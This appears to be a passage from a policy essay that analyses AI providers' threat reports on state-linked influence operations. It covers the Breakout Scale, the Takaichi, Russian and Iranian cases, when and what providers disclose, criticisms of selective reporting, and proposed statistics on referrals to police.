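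For influence operations, OpenAI's format is the most useful because it shows what the operators did and whether it got any attention. Google's approach better shows how a whole country's hackers use AI, but an editor could not use it to check whether a particular contributor was real.

### How OpenAI measures an operation's reach

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far their material spreads. Ben Nimmo devised it in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator.

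| Level | How far the material spreads | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | An Iranian operation's social media comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Posts linked to the Russian network Rybar |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Articles on Argentine news sites defending an alleged Russian cult leader |
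| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | A Russian campaign in Latin America |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | |

None of the five operations in the May 2024 report rated above level 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo told NPR that AI could increase the volume of propaganda and improve translations, but didn't solve the problem of getting it in front of people credibly (Michigan Public, 2024).

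A Rybar case in OpenAI's February 2026 report supports him. A user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, but since they all came from the same prompt, the difference in followers most likely explains the difference in views.

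Investigators also look for signs that other people spread the material. When OpenAI (2025) returned to an operation called "Stop News", it counted about 255,000 views on the operation's YouTube channel but found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or cited them in the media. In another case, OpenAI rated an operation's public posts at level 2 but had too little evidence to rate its covert activity.

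The scale can rank a small operation above a much larger one. The campaign for the alleged cult leader reached the low end of level 4 because some regional news sites published its articles, although its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. Rybar reached only level 3, even though its main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A reader who sees only the levels could easily think the first campaign was more influential.

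A campaign can also reach people without persuading them. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but questions whether these campaigns change public opinion. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who didn't, which a provider can't do from its chat logs.

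### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The user's plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, accusing Takaichi of far-right links, and posting messages to stir up anger over American tariffs.

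ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The account was still open, either because OpenAI was watching it or because nobody had noticed the first request. The second request included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which investigators could then search for.

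The investigators found the hashtag on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, alongside memes about Takaichi. The campaign had attracted almost no attention. No YouTube video they found had more than four views, and the most popular Pixiv meme had 108. The user's report said that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the investigators probably saw only part of the campaign. OpenAI didn't give it a breakout rating, but it would probably have been a 2.

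The status reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

A low score for reach would be misleading, because much of this work targeted individuals. The user described circulating a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. A threat like that can frighten someone even if few other people see it. The user also described filing thousands of abuse reports to get another critic's X account restricted. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account but couldn't confirm why.

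Outsiders can confirm that somebody ran these campaigns, because the memes were public and Voice of America's Chinese service reported on the fake obituaries in 2023. But they have to trust OpenAI about who it was, since only OpenAI has seen the prompts and the evidence connecting the user to the police.

### The Russian and Iranian false fronts

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI described two operations that hid behind invented journalists and researchers (OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*).

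The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. They controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on India's relations with Latin America. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that they used the false name Mia Clark to hire and pay local researchers, and that the center published more than 60 articles, many with original research. The researchers apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

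The operators' main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. In May 2026, by their own account, they emailed schools in Lima, posing as the city's education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement many Poles blame for wartime massacres. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament.

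OpenAI rated the operation at level 5, the highest it had given, presumably because a politician had responded. The press articles are good evidence of reach. The claim that schools held the events is weaker evidence, because it comes from operators who wanted to impress their boss and also took credit for things they hadn't done. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the operation's false claims led to fact-checks and official denials, which outsiders can look up.

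OpenAI found possible links between the operators and Politology, a Russian organisation with roots in the network of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Wagner mercenary group. The operators had claimed credit for stunts that others had attributed to Politology, such as a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They had also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about the organisation. Neither fact proves that they worked for Politology, and OpenAI did not conclude that they did.

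Lautman describes leaked documents, published by journalists at Forbidden Stories in February, which indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. In July, researchers at INPACT found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, though they didn't connect those accounts to the false research center. OpenAI might be able to determine whether there is a connection by comparing the invoices with its own payment records.

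The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to pitch articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, and rated this part of the operation at level 4. The operators seemed to be a commercial firm working for a client, but OpenAI couldn't identify them.

OpenAI didn't name the outlets, according to Antoniuk. Bot Mutiny notes that NPR identified two of them, the Middle East Monitor and the community section of the Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication. Posting on an open page is much easier than persuading an editor to publish an article, so the level 4 rating depends on the other outlets. Naming every outlet would have let outsiders check the rating and helped readers who had already seen the articles. OpenAI may have wanted to spare outlets that had been deceived, but it could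 have contacted them first, then named any that left the articles up without a correction.

### What to reveal, and when

A provider can often tell which country an account came from before it knows who was paying the user. The evidence may include the language of the prompts, the hours of activity and signs that the user hid their internet connection. None of this proves that a government was involved, because private firms also sell influence campaigns, and a careful operator can imitate someone in another country. A provider should name a state when it has evidence of official involvement, and otherwise give only the likely country of origin. OpenAI did this well in October when it set out the evidence about Politology and left open whether a government was involved.

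When to publish depends on what partners still have to do. One investigation in OpenAI's February report began with a lead from Meta, which removed Facebook pages posing as African news outlets. Publishing before Meta had acted would have given the operators time to rename the pages or delete evidence. But banning the operators also alerts them, so after the ban a long delay mostly keeps the public uninformed. A few days or weeks should usually be enough. If an election is close, the provider can publish a short notice immediately and the full analysis later. The Takaichi case appeared about four months after the user's first request, which would have been far too late if the campaign had been succeeding.

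Providers can publish much of what they find without revealing how they found it. Publishing hashtags, web domains and false names helps others search for the same operation. Describing the exact pattern that triggered a flag mostly helps the operators avoid it. Operators already adapt to what readers notice. Two operations in the February report removed em dashes from articles to hide that AI had written them, which garbled the text in one case.

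Publishing findings can harm innocent people. The researchers at the Social Research Center may now struggle to find work, although OpenAI helped them by saying that they seemed to have acted in good faith. A provider should leave out the names of ordinary users, wait for any appeal against the ban to finish before identifying someone, and correct mistakes as prominently as it made the accusation. In 2025 Microsoft named four people in a lawsuit over a scheme that abused its AI service. Naming people in court is harsher, but it lets them answer the evidence before a judge.

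People who sincerely hold the same opinions as a covert campaign also need protection. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts of Chinese origin that campaigned against new data centres in the United States. Many Americans oppose data centres for their own reasons, and a careless summary could make them all sound like Chinese agents. A provider would help prevent this by reporting how many fake accounts there were and how little attention they received.

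### Criticisms of threat reports

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. That selection is reasonable for a report meant to warn people about new methods, but it means readers can't use the report to estimate how common each kind of misuse is or whether it is increasing.

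Politics can also influence which cases a provider publishes. OpenAI's October 2025 report presented its work as part of building "democratic AI" and stopping authoritarian governments from misusing the technology. A company that promotes this message and does business with the American government may be less eager to expose an operation by the United States or an ally. OpenAI's first influence report did include an Israeli firm, so any such bias isn't absolute. A provider could reassure readers by publishing its criteria for choosing cases and the number it left out, by country and type.

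Reports don't currently give the total number of operations found, so thirty exposed operations could be nearly everything OpenAI found or a small fraction of it. Publishing a total wouldn't reveal any of the investigations, some of which have to stay secret for a while.

Critics also complain that the reports serve as advertising. The Takaichi case produced accurate headlines about ChatGPT refusing to help a Chinese operation, but the user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on similar operations, which was less flattering. OpenAI also had a stake in the data centre case, because it needs data centres and was a target of the campaign. It found no meaningful breakout there, and justified publishing as a way to help others detect foreign manipulation.

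A company's self-interest is a good reason to let somebody else check its findings, even though it doesn't make them false. Starting in 2018, Twitter released large archives of posts from state-backed operations so that researchers could test its conclusions. AI providers can't publish private chats as freely, because the chats may contain details about victims. But they could show redacted prompts to a few independent researchers, who would publish whether they agreed with the attribution and the rating.

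Publicity can also bring an audience to a campaign that had failed to find one. The videos about Takaichi had at most four views when OpenAI checked, and news organisations around the world then covered the campaign. Exaggerating the threat can also lead people to suspect that anyone who disagrees with them online is a foreign agent. Operators who inflate their results for their bosses would presumably cite a level 5 rating as evidence of success.

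This is a good argument for careful reporting, but never reporting failures would also do harm. The failed campaign led investigators to a much more serious effort against dissidents, and a method that fails once may work later with a better-known account. OpenAI reduces the risk by assessing impact in each case. It could reduce the risk further by putting that assessment in the first sentence and listing hashtags in a data file instead of reprinting the memes.

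### Counting referrals to the police

A threat report explains a few cases in detail. Transparency statistics count all the events of one kind, such as bans or government requests, and can show whether a rare case is part of a trend. A company that publishes detailed threat reports can still withhold its statistics, or the reverse.

OpenAI's Trust & transparency page counts requests from governments and reports of child abuse material, but not the users the company refers to police on its own initiative. OpenAI has separately said that it referred more than 200 users in the third quarter of 2026, and it publishes general criteria for making referrals. Anthropic's statistics, as the Future of Life Institute listed them in 2025, covered bans, appeals, child abuse reports and police requests, but not its own referrals. Google and Microsoft have published counts of government requests for years,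 but those don't cover referrals either.

Aaronson and Moreno (2026) suggest in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* that one reason companies are hard to hold to account is that responsibility is spread among executives and system designers. A provider could partly address this by naming the job title of whoever makes the final decision on a referral. That would have helped after Tumbler Ridge, because accounts differ on whether staff or managers decided not to call the police.

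An outsider would need several figures to judge a provider, and the law requires few of them.

| Figure | Why it matters | Does a law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to police, by type of harm | Reveals sudden changes in the threshold | Canada's Bill C-34 would require the total but not the breakdown |
| What police found after each referral, as totals | Shows how many referrals were useful | No general requirement |
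| Time from flag to human review, and from review to referral | Shows whether urgent cases get urgent attention | No; the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires median times for other tasks, such as handling complaints |
| Flags raised, and the share that a person read | Reveals a shortage of reviewers | No, though the DSA requires information on automated tools' accuracy |
| Bans by type of violation, with appeals and reversals | Separates dangerous users from spam and billing problems | Largely, for services the DSA covers |
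| Warnings sent to victims and targets | Shows whether the provider did more than close accounts | No general requirement |
| Influence operations found, including unpublished ones | Shows how selective the threat reports are | No general requirement |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but not how many users they report. The Canadian bill comes closest to requiring companies to publish that number, although it is still before Parliament.

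Companies could publish most of these figures now without identifying anyone. A report of one referral in a small country might reveal who was referred, but companies could reduce that risk by combining countries or publishing once a year. Outcomes are harder to publish because they depend on the police replying. A provider could start by asking for a one-line answer on each case and publishing how many police forces sent one.
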